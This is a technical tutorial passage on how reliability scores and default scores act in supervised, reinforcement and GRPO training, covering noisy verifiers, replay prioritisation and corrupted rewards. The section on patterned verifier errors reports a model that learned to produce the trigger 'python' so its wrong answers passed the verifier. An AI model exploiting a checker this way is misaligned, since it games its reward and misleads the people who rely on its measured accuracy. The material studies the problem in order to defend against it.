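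A soft target should use the 8.3%, the probability that this particular record is right given all the evidence. Using 0.9 instead would train the network to predict that most flagged payments are frauds. The noise-corrected likelihood should use the 0.9, the reviewer's accuracy, because it combines that figure with the network's own estimate. If the network's estimate of the chance of fraud is already 1%, the resulting target is 8.3%. A score of 0.083 in this formula would mean that the reviewer is almost always wrong, so each flag would push the network away from "fraud". The unbiased loss also uses the reviewer's accuracy, and it needs enough independent records for its overshoots to cancel.

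The weighted loss assumes that an unreliable record carries no information. This can suit a garbled file, but not a source whose errors are all in the same direction. The mixture loss needs the probability that the record came from a sound process, judged before considering whether the answer is plausible. If the scorer has already lowered the score because the answer is surprising, the loss will discount the answer twice. Inverse-variance weighting needs the typical size of an error, and the power prior's exponent sets how much an old record counts relative to a new one.

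## How a score acts on reinforcement-learning transitions

A transition (s, a, r, s′) has several parts, each of which can be flawed on its own, whereas in an input-output pair usually only the label is in doubt. A faulty sensor may misreport the reward r. A learned simulator may produce a next state s′ that the real environment would never reach. The action a in a demonstration may not be worth copying. Even an accurately recorded transition can cause a bad update in Q-learning, because the target depends partly on the learner's own estimate of the value of s′, which may be wrong.

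A single score for the whole transition doesn't distinguish these cases. When only the reward is doubtful, s′ is still good evidence of where the action leads, and a low weight on the whole transition wastes that evidence. A developer could instead fit a separate reward predictor, weight only the predictor's loss by c, and use its prediction in place of r. A doubtful next state justifies a low weight on the whole update, since the target depends on it. A poor demonstration should get a low weight when the learner copies actions, but it can keep its full weight when the learner estimates values, because an accurate record of a bad action helps the learner estimate how bad that action is. A score for a doubtful value estimate needs recalculating as training proceeds.

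### The weighted temporal-difference loss

The gap between Q-learning's target and its current estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the end of an episode there is no next state, and the target is just r. Ordinary training minimises ½δ² while holding the target fixed. With a reliability score, the loss becomes

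½ · c · δ²

If the estimates are stored in a table, the update is Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · c · δ, where η is the learning rate, c is the score and δ is the temporal-difference error. The score shortens the step towards the target without changing it.

Suppose an episode ends after one action, and the agent's memory holds two records of that action, one with a reward of 10 and a reliability score of c = 0.2, the other with a reward of 1 and c = 1. Unweighted training settles at the mean reward, 5.5. Weighted training settles at (0.2 × 10 + 1 × 1)/(0.2 + 1) = 2.5. A developer might instead multiply each reward by its score, which changes the rewards to 2 and 1 and the estimate to 1.5.

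Scaling the reward assumes that zero is the right guess when nothing is known, but the zero point of a reward is often arbitrary. If the designer of this task added 100 to every reward, the weighted estimate would rise by 100, to 102.5. The scaled estimate would be (22 + 101)/2 = 61.5, far below both recorded rewards. Scaling also turns a doubtful penalty of −10 into −2, which makes a possibly dangerous action look almost harmless.

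The weighted estimate depends on how often each record occurs. Five copies of the doubtful record have as much weight as the trusted one and bring the estimate back to 5.5, and 45 copies bring it to 9.1. Copies can accumulate because an agent that seeks reward will keep returning to an action that seems to give a reward of 10. If a single broken sensor produced all the copies, they are one piece of evidence, and scores that ignore this will let repetition of the error distort the estimate.

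### How a doubtful value spreads

Now suppose that the doubtful transition is the only data at its state, B. The reward is 10, the score is 0.2 and the episode ends there. The estimate at B still goes to 10 because no other data offsets the transition, so the weight only delays the error. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of zero, the estimate passes 9.9 after 44 updates without the weight and after 228 with it.

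The error then spreads through correct transitions. Suppose a trusted step with c = 1 and no reward leads from state A to B, and the discount is 0.9. Because B's value is mistakenly 10, the target for A is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and A's value is updated toward it at full speed. A trusted step into A, also with no reward, then has a target of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If another action at A earns a well-checked reward of 5, the agent will go to B instead.

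Passing the low score backwards, so that the step from A to B also gets a weight of 0.2, would slow the spread but lead to the same values, because nothing pulls the estimate at B away from 10. One remedy is to add an extra record of value zero and weight 1 at any state that, like B, has only doubtful data. The estimate at B is then (0.2 × 10 + 1 × 0)/1.2 = 1.67, and the estimate for the step from A to B becomes 1.5, so the agent takes the 5. The final values now depend on the score, but the problem of choosing a sensible zero returns. In a neural network, nearby states share parameters, so trusted data from states similar to B can also hold its estimate down, but the false 10 can raise the estimates of those states too.

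### Replay by surprise and by reliability

Many value-learning systems store transitions in a replay memory and train on random draws from it. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed drawing surprising transitions more often. In the standard formula, which *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes as its starting point for language models, the probability of drawing transition i is

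P(i) = pᵢ^α / (p₁^α + … + p_N^α)

where the priority pᵢ is the size of the TD error plus a small constant, and α sets how strongly priorities matter. (New transitions, which have no TD error yet, enter at the highest priority.)

The TD error is a poor guide to which transitions to replay when records can be wrong. If the network's estimate is 1 and a broken sensor reports 10, the TD error is 9. At α = 1, the learner draws that transition about 90 times as often as one with an error of 0.1. Schaul and colleagues note that the TD error can be a poor estimate of how much there is to learn from a transition.

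Prioritized replay usually includes a correction that multiplies each loss by (1/(N · P(i)))^β, with β rising to 1 over training. At β = 1, a transition drawn twice as often counts half as much per draw, so the average update is the same as under uniform replay. If a developer draws transitions in proportion to c and leaves this correction on, the score therefore stops affecting the average update once β reaches 1.

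Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, added a reliability score for the target. Their argument is that a target near the end of an episode rests on few estimates, while an early one inherits the errors of everything that follows. For step t of a finished episode, the score is

R = 1 − (sum of the TD errors after step t) / (sum of all TD errors in the episode)

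with every error taken as positive. The priority is R times the TD error, apart from two exponents that dampen extreme values. In a four-step episode with equal errors, the scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The method draws the four steps with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, where ordinary prioritized replay would draw each with probability 25%. The learner therefore tends to settle the last steps first and work backwards.

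Pleiss and colleagues compared the two methods using the same agent and random seeds. Over 20 runs on each of three small control problems, their method reached the maximum score in 21% to 29% fewer training steps. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, 95% of its runs reached that score, compared with 80% for ordinary prioritized replay. On five Atari games, its best scores were 30% higher on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. It scored higher on four of the games and tied on the fifth. For the version published at ICLR 2026, they extended the tests to ten Atari games, and their method also beat uniform replay.

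These results concern errors in the learner's estimates, and the method assumes that recorded rewards are correct. The last step of an episode always has R = 1 because its target is the recorded reward. In the example above, the false 10 at B would get the highest reliability and, at first, a large TD error, so the learner would draw it very often. Once the estimates settled at 10 and 9, all the TD errors would be zero, but the values would still be wrong. The theory behind the method assumes that later TD errors limit the bias in a target, and a consistent false reward breaks that assumption.

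### Simulated next states and imperfect demonstrations

An agent can reduce the real experience it needs by learning a model of its environment and training on transitions that the model generates. In *Learning to Reweight Imaginary Transitions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to give each generated transition a weight between 0 and 1. The network's inputs include the state, the action, and how much several copies of the environment model disagree about the next state and reward. They also include the earlier steps of the same simulated sequence, because prediction errors build up over successive steps.

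The algorithm weights simulated transitions without anyone labeling them right or wrong. It makes a trial update to the value and policy networks using weighted simulated data, then measures the loss on real transitions. A simulated transition's weight goes up if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient from real data, and down if the two conflict. The final weight multiplies both the value loss and the policy loss.

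On six simulated robot tasks with 200,000 steps of real experience, the weighted version beat the unweighted one on five. Weighting raised the task score from 2,674 to 4,962 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, but lowered it from 11,854 to 9,780 on HalfCheetah. The largest gain, from 1,437 to 11,756 on a slim humanoid, came with a standard deviation of 11,152, so results varied widely between runs. The learned weight measures how much a transition helps the current learner, not how accurate it is. Huang and colleagues point out that a fairly inaccurate transition can still improve a very inaccurate value function.

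*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) scores demonstrations for feasibility and optimality. The robots in this work learn from demonstrators with different bodies, such as a three-joint arm that learns from a seven-joint one. The feasibility score measures whether the learner could follow the demonstrated path. A network picks the actions that should take the learner from each demonstrated state to the next, a simulator carries them out, and the score falls from 1 to 0 as the resulting path moves away from the demonstration. The optimality score measures how good the path is, adjusted for the starting position, because a car that starts next to its goal earns more reward than one that starts far away.

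The two scores together set how often the learner samples each demonstrated state transition. This weighting improved the learned policies in four simulated environments and on a real robot avoiding an obstacle. A demonstration from the seven-joint arm may accurately record expert behavior and still warrant a score near zero. If the developer stored that score in a general-purpose reliability field, a later user could wrongly conclude that the recording was faulty.

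### Weighting the advantage

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They change the probability of an action in proportion to its advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than a baseline such as the average reward. With a reliability score the update is

θ ← θ + η · c · A · ∇log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. It matters whether the score multiplies the advantage or the reward. Suppose a language model writes four answers to one question, and a checker gives the first two a reward of 1 and the others 0. The second verdict has a score of 0.2 and the rest have a score of 1.

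| Answer | Reward | c | Ordinary advantage | Advantage × c | Reward × c, then subtract mean | Weighted mean as baseline, then × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.375 |

If the score multiplies the reward before the advantage is computed, the second answer falls below the group's average, and training makes it less likely even though the only evidence about it is favourable. Multiplying the advantage instead keeps the correct sign, but the four advantages no longer sum to zero. The weighted mean in the last column corrects this.

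Subtracting a baseline b from the reward r normally doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all the answers sum to 1. It does change the gradient when the reliability score c differs between answers. The weighted update then maximises the average of c · (r − b), so the choice of b affects what the model is trained to do. With b = 0.5, a wrong answer (r = 0) counts as −0.5 if its verdict is trusted (c = 1) but only −0.1 if its verdict is doubtful (c = 0.2), so training favours wrong answers that are hard to check over those that are easy to check.

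A score that depends only on the question avoids this problem and suits cases where the answer key is doubtful. However, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train language models on reasoning tasks, can cancel the score's effect because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If a score of 0.2 multiplies all four rewards, the mean and standard deviation both shrink to 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. To affect training, the score has to multiply the advantages after the division.

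### Scores for critics and for single turns

Language-model agents often take many steps before they learn whether the task succeeded. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, uses a value network called the critic to work out which steps helped. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested such critics by sampling several actions from the same point and playing each one out repeatedly. Far from the end of a task, the critics' rankings of the actions were close to chance.

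Their method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts the probability of eventual success. A step that raises this probability gets positive credit and a step that lowers it gets negative credit. Because the predictions may be poor, a reliability score c multiplies this credit before the algorithm adds it to the ordinary advantage:

advantage = ordinary advantage + β · c · success credit

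When c is near zero, the agent uses the ordinary advantage, so a low score doesn't stop learning, as it would if the score multiplied the whole update.

The score c is the product of two measures of the predictor's quality, each limited to the range from 0 to 1. The first compares the predictor's mean squared error, known as the Brier score, with that of always predicting the average success rate. The second is the share of variance in success that the predictions explain, and it differs from the first only by a term for the predictor's average bias. If half the tasks succeed, always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, so a predictor with an error of 0.10 gets 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.6 on the first measure. If it has no average bias, it also gets 0.6 on the second, and c is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

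In tests with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, SCALE scored 51.75% on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 48.00% without reliability weighting, 46.25% with no success credit and 36.25% for PPO. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the scores were 49.12%, 45.83%, 43.97% and 26.68%, respectively. Reliability weighting therefore added 3 to 4 points. Part of that gain may come from less success credit overall. A version with a constant weight below 1 would test this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

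*Loupe* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026) scores each turn of an agent that searches the web for facts and images and then writes instructions for a video generator. For every request, a language model lists what the agent needs to establish. A judge model then gives each turn a credit between 0 and 2. The credit starts at 1 and rises for verified evidence or falls for irrelevant searches and unsupported claims. In one example, the agent got 0.50 for repeatedly failing to browse an archive and 1.60 for retrieving the relevant page.

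When the agent learns from recorded examples, the credits are loss weights, so each token of the successful retrieval counts 3.2 times as much as a token of the failed browsing. When it learns by reinforcement, the credits are rewards, which the algorithm compares turn by turn across six attempts at the same request. Zeng and colleagues rated the finished videos for 150 requests. Plain imitation of the examples scored 62.00 out of 100, and weighted imitation scored 64.47. Adding reinforcement to weighted imitation raised the score to 70.67 with turn-level rewards, but only to 66.13 with one reward per attempt. Pooling turns from different positions before comparing them reduced the turn-level score to 67.93.

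Loupe's loss weights only change how much each turn counts relative to the others in the same example. The algorithm divides the credits by their sum, so an example in which every turn gets 0.5 has the same influence as one in which every turn gets 1.6. The normalisation removes any overall score for the example, as it does with a question-level score in GRPO.

### Correcting a verifier with known error rates

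In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program or model called a verifier checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose it accepts wrong answers at a false-positive rate FP and rejects right ones at a false-negative rate FN. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted the unbiased corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues to this situation. For rewards of 0 and 1, the corrected reward is

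(observed reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

If a verifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and an observed reward of 0 to −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The average corrected reward is then 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0 for a wrong one. If the two error rates are equal and the verifier's accuracy is c, the corrected reward is (observed reward − (1 − c))/(2c − 1). At c = 0.9, this formula changes a 1 to 1.125, the same overshoot as in supervised learning.

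The correction matters most in tasks with many steps. Suppose the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the sensor reports a false 1 on 10% of the other steps. Ignoring discounting, an agent that wanders for 50 steps collects a reward of about 5, more than it would get by going straight to the goal. The correction reduces this false reward to zero on average.

Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with corrected rewards still converges to the optimal values, but the correction increases variance. Their bound on the amount of data required grows by a factor of 1/(1 − FP − FN)², which is about 2 for the rates above and 100 for rates of 40% and 50%. When the rates are unknown, the method estimates them by comparing repeated observations of the same state and action, which works only if the true reward there never varies. On five Atari games, the correction raised PPO's average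 score by 84.6% with 10% errors and by 80.8% with 30%. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the error model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals and giving the probability that an error moves a reward from each interval to another.

For a language model that gets one reward per answer, subtracting the group's mean already removes the average reward that false positives add, but the remaining signal is weaker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the remaining fraction as J = 1 − FP − FN, where FP and FN are the false-positive and false-negative rates. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model learns when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. As long as J is positive, the theory predicts that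 errors mainly slow learning and do not change the final result.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) reach a less optimistic conclusion for the usual case, where a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The signal is weaker but the penalty is unchanged, so accuracy settles at a lower level. They flipped rewards at known rates and trained small models with and without the correction, using Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The percentages below are accuracies on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

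| Model and test | FP, FN | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The correction helped in every case but rarely restored the original accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues also used real reward models as verifiers, setting aside 20% of the data to estimate the error rates. One reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones, and correcting for this raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. The gains on programming tasks were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

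When Dr. GRPO uses a single pair of rates, the correction only rescales the advantages. Subtracting the group mean cancels the FP term, and dividing by J multiplies every advantage by the same constant, which is 1.43 when J is 0.7. A developer would get the same update by multiplying the learning rate by 1.43 and cutting the penalty to 70% of its strength, so an uncorrected run with those two settings retuned would be a fair baseline.

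Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction, since dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor. El Mansouri and colleagues point this out and replace the divisor with an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. They also ran the version in which the correction cancels, which should match the uncorrected runs exactly. With one reward model it scored 72.8%, against 76.5% for no correction. This 3.7-point gap between equivalent updates suggests that scores vary a lot between runs by chance. The gap is more than half the size of the biggest gain with a real reward model.

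Evidence is mixed on whether uncorrected errors do lasting harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and found average results within 1 point of the error-free run at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They caution that the confidence intervals allow larger losses. The errors in those runs affected whole groups of answers at once. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping just 10% of individual verdicts in the same study lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the gap with error-free training persisted in two small Qwen2.5 models even when more computation was used to generate more answers per question.

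The type of error matters as well as J. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks, averaged over three seeds. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 47.8% with 10% false negatives and to 46.8% with 10% false positives, although J is 0.9 in both cases. GRPO's divisor offers a partial explanation. In the analysis by El Mansouri and colleagues, errors multiply GRPO's gradient by J and by the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. On a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, 10% false negatives leave 94% of the gradient, while 10% false positives leave only 69%, because most of the answers are wrong and could be marked correct by mistake. On a question that it gets right 90% of the time, the two percentages are swapped.

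Gupta and Joshi describe another correction, by Cai and colleagues (2025), that needs only the false-negative rate. It estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier model. When the original verifier rejected right answers because of their format, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With naturally occurring verifier errors, such corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. When wrong answer keys came from the model's own typical mistakes, the correction failed even with the true error rates.

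### Errors that more data cannot reveal

All these formulas assume that errors occur at random among right answers and among wrong answers. But a model can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". The model learned to produce the trigger, and its true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Such errors sometimes stall or ruin training even when the initial error rate is low. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

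*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt and colleagues, provides the theory for such cases. In its model, the observed reward in a state may be wrong every time, so repeated visits don't average out the error. Wang and colleagues summarise the paper's "no free lunch" theorem as showing that, without assumptions about the corruption, any agent can be misled.

For example, suppose an agent can stay in state X or state Y and observes a reward of 1 in both. The true reward could be 1 in X and 0 in Y, or the reverse. The observations are identical in both cases, however long the agent explores. If it spends a share q of its time in X, its average true reward per step is q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, so no strategy can guarantee more than 0.5.

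A reliability score can break the tie, but only if it uses information from outside the reward channel. For example, if an engineer has inspected the sensor at X and gives its readings a score of 0.05, the agent has reason to choose Y. A score computed from the observed rewards alone, such as one based on TD errors, will be the same in both worlds.

Everitt and colleagues show that richer data can sometimes solve the problem completely. In what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another, for example by asking a supervisor from a safe place. If at most two states give false reports and five different states report on the reward of a given state, the majority report is right. The condition limits the number of corrupted sources, not how often a typical reading is wrong, so a hundred readings from the same faulty sensor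 still count as one corrupted source.

Without richer data, an agent can reduce the damage by quantilising, which means choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward meets a threshold. Suppose 10 of 1,000 states have broken sensors that show the maximum reward when the true reward is zero, and 190 others have a true reward of at least 0.8. An agent that maximises observed reward may settle in a broken state and receive no true reward. An agent that picks at random from the 200 states showing 0.8 or more lands in a broken state 5% of the time, and its true reward averages at least 0.76. This protection depends on good states outnumbering broken ones above the threshold, and Everitt and colleagues left open when an agent could find a suitable threshold by itself.

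## What one default score does to unassessed data

In a large dataset, nearly every example will have the default score d. If every example has the same score and the score is used as a loss weight, it mostly changes the speed of training, and with common optimisers it may not even do that. The default matters when some examples have other scores, when the loss has a term that d doesn't multiply, or when the score enters the loss other than as a weight.

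### A dataset with no assessed examples

If all N examples have the score d, the weighted loss is

(1/N) · [d·ℓ₁ + … + d·ℓ_N] = d · L

where L is the ordinary average loss. Multiplying a function by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum, so the best parameters are the same for d = 0.9 and d = 0.01. Under plain gradient descent, each step becomes η·d·∇L, which is what a learning rate of η·d would give. At d = 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps to get equally far, and doubling η restores the original run exactly. If the software divides by the sum of the weights, d appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

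Most large networks train with Adam or a variant of it, which adjusts the step for each parameter. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by

η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. A default d multiplies m by d and √v by d, so the step becomes η · m / (√v + ε/d). The only remaining effect is that ε looks larger. For a parameter with a typical gradient of 0.0001, a default of 0.01 shortens the step by about 1%. *Unit Scaling* (2023) credits Kingma and Ba with the observation that Adam ignores such rescaling, and relies on it for a proof in which ε is zero.

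The cancellation requires d to stay constant over time. With the usual settings, m reflects roughly the last 10 steps and v roughly the last 1,000. If a developer raises the default from 0.1 to 1 mid-training, m adapts much faster than v. For a parameter with a steady gradient, the steps grow to about five times their normal length within 20 updates, then slowly shrink back. If the developer instead lowers the default from 1 to 0.1, the steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal length and take several thousand updates to recover.

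Adam removes only a factor that all examples share, so differences between examples remain. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where such differences arise by accident. Forecasting models usually rescale each series before predicting, and many programs convert the prediction back to the original units before computing the loss. Under squared error, a series with values ten times as large then gets a gradient 100 times as large.

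In a test with artificial waves and plain gradient descent, the accidental weights were in the ratio 1:10:100, and the model learned the largest waves 50 times faster than the smallest. The gap persisted when the researchers matched the overall size of the gradient. When they pretrained four forecasting architectures with AdamW, a variant of Adam, removing the accidental weights lowered forecast error in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 18.8% on one group of benchmarks and 21.9% on another.

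### Penalties that the default does not multiply

Developers often add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, known as weight decay or L2 regularisation. The total is then d·L + (λ/2)·‖θ‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by d gives L + (λ/2d)·‖θ‖², which is minimised by the same parameters. A default of 0.1 therefore gives the same solution as making the penalty ten times as strong.

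Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every input. The average label is 1, the loss is ½(θ − 1)² and λ is 0.1. The best θ is d/(d + λ), which is 0.91 at d = 1, 0.83 at d = 0.5 and 0.50 at d = 0.1. A developer who lowers d only to express doubt about the labels also moves every prediction towards zero.

Whether this happens in practice depends on where the software applies the penalty. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed AdamW, which shrinks the parameters in a separate step after Adam rescales the loss gradient. The paper showed that under plain gradient descent, this shrinkage is equivalent to a penalty in the loss with λ equal to the shrinkage rate divided by the learning rate, but that the two differ under Adam. Its equations give the following effects of a uniform default.

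| Training method | Effect of the same d on every example |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, no penalty | Steps are d times as long; same solution |
| Plain gradient descent, either form of weight decay | Penalty acts 1/d times as strongly |
| Adam, no penalty | Almost none |
| Adam, penalty in the loss | Penalty acts 1/d times as strongly |
| AdamW | Almost none |
| Weights divided by their sum | None |

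In reinforcement learning of language models, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is β times the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the default multiplies the reward but not the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) · exp(d · reward / β)

Here too, d = 0.1 acts like a penalty ten times as strong. Suppose the starting model answers correctly 20% of the time, right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy then answers correctly 65% of the time at d = 1, 40% at d = 0.5 and 23% at d = 0.1. Adam can't cancel this effect, because d changes the balance between two terms of the loss, not only their total size. A developer who doesn't want this effect can multiply the penalty by d as well, or divide the weights by their average.

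### Defaults in the other loss treatments

A uniform default matters more when it is used as a soft target or as the accuracy in a noise-corrected likelihood. Suppose the right answer to a type of question is always "yes", but annotators record "yes" only 70% of the time. A flexible network trained on many such questions learns a probability p for "yes". Every record has the correct score, 0.7.

Weighting multiplies every loss by 0.7, so the network still learns the recorded frequency, 0.70. With soft targets, a recorded "yes" has a target of 0.7 and a recorded "no" has a target of 0.3, so the network learns the average, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Under the noise-corrected likelihood, a recorded "yes" has probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), where p is the network's probability that the true answer is "yes". This equals the recorded frequency when p = 1, so the network learns the true probability,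 1.00. The unbiased corrected loss also gives 1.00.

The noise-corrected likelihood needs an accurate default, as the next table shows. Annotators are right 70% of the time in every row, and only the default changes.

| Default d | Weighted loss | Soft target | Noise-corrected likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
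| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | No gradient |

With a default score of d = 0.6, the network still gives the correct answer a probability of 1.00, but only because a probability can't go any higher. On an ambiguous question where the true probability of "yes" is 0.8, annotators with 70% accuracy record "yes" 62% of the time. A network trained on those labels with the noise-corrected likelihood learns the true 0.80 if d = 0.7 but learns 1.00 if d = 0.6, so a default that is too pessimistic makes the network overconfident.

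The choice hardly matters if the developer needs only the likelier answer. Every entry above 0.5 means "yes", and the three treatments give the same likelier answer as long as d is above 0.5 and both answers have the same error rate. The default then affects only the network's confidence.

### Mixing assessed and unassessed data

Now suppose that 1,000 examples have been through an assessment and have a score of 0.9, while the other 99,000 have the default. With loss weights, the assessed examples' share of the total weight is

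900 / (900 + 99,000·d)

The table also gives the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the records are equally noisy, their weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of that many records.

| Policy | d | Assessed share of weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust by default | 1 | 0.9% | 99,990 |
| Base rate, if 80% are sound | 0.8 | 1.1% | 99,985 |
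| Half weight | 0.5 | 1.8% | 99,380 |
| Distrust by default | 0.05 | 15% | 32,362 |
| Equal shares | about 0.009 | 50% | 3,960 |
| Exclude | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

There are so few assessed examples that any default that looks like a plausible probability leaves them with almost no influence. To give them half the total weight, the developer has to set the default below 0.01, which makes the dataset of 100,000 records statistically equivalent to about 4,000 equally weighted ones.

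Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the task is to estimate how often the answer to a question is "yes", and the true rate is about 50%. The assessed records are accurate on average, while the unassessed ones overstate the rate by an amount b. If s is the assessed share of the weight, the expected squared error of the estimate is

s² · 0.25/1,000 + (1 − s)² · (0.25/99,000 + b²)

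With b = 0, the best default is 0.9, the same weight as for the assessed records. If 1% of the records are wrongly labeled "yes" instead of "no", the bias is one percentage point and the best default is 0.022. With a bias of three points, it is 0.0025. The best weight for a label that is right 99% of the time can therefore be about 0.02, because averaging over 99,000 records removes random errors but not a shared one. For the same reason, the best exponent in a power prior shrinks as the old dataset grows.

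The calculation assumes that the assessed and unassessed examples affect the same prediction. If the assessed examples are all about medicine and the unassessed ones cover everything else, a flexible network can fit both. The default score then has little effect on what the network learns about history, because no assessed examples counteract the unassessed ones there.

Dividing by the sum of the weights within each batch also reduces the influence of assessed data. With 1% of the data assessed, about 72% of batches of 32 examples contain no assessed example. In those batches the default cancels out and the unassessed examples get full weight. A default chosen to give assessed examples half the influence therefore gives them only about 21%, and no default above zero can raise their share beyond 27.5%. Dividing by the average weight of the whole dataset avoids this problem. Adam also avoids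 it, because its running averages extend over many batches.

### Choosing between trust and distrust

If unassessed examples get a default score of 1 and assessors score honestly, an example that an expert has examined and scored 0.9 gets less weight than one nobody has examined. This default makes more sense if assessors only look for faults and lower the score when they find one, because a score of 1 then means "no known fault".

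A low default score gives the assessed examples more influence, but it also amplifies any way they differ from the rest of the data. If assessors have mostly checked English questions about medicine, a default of 0.05 shifts the total weight towards English and medicine. Topics that assessors haven't reached lose influence even when their labels are excellent.

The base rate is the only calibrated default among these. In a weighted loss it behaves almost like full trust, as the table shows, so it is mainly useful in treatments that need a real probability. It also hides differences between sources. If half the unassessed data comes from reference works that are right 95% of the time and half from forum posts that are right 65% of the time, a single default of 0.8 is wrong for both. Setting a separate default for each source requires only a small sample from each.

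Excluding unassessed data is reasonable when the assessed set is large enough for the task. A set of 1,000 examples is rarely large enough to train a neural network from scratch, but it may be enough for a network that already has most of the relevant abilities.

The default score needed for each of these policies depends on the loss. In a weighted loss, a default close to zero makes training largely ignore a record. In a noise-corrected likelihood for yes/no labels, the score that does this is 0.5, and a default of 0.05 trains the network to predict the opposite of the label on nearly every record. A developer who switches from one loss to the other therefore has to change the default too.

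It also helps to mark unassessed examples as unassessed instead of storing a default score for them. A stored 0.8 could mean that someone examined the example and had some doubts, or that nobody examined it. If the score field stays empty until training starts, the developer can change the default later without overwriting real assessments. Trott's "unknown" label keeps the same distinction in the training text.

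### When auditors choose what to check

The average score of the assessed examples is a valid estimate of the base rate only if the assessors chose at random. Suppose that 80% of 100,000 items are sound, and that auditors check the 1,000 that look most suspicious and find that only 300 are sound. The other 99,000 items include 80,000 − 300 = 79,700 sound ones, or 80.5%. The default score for these unassessed items should therefore be 0.805, far above the audited average of 0.30.

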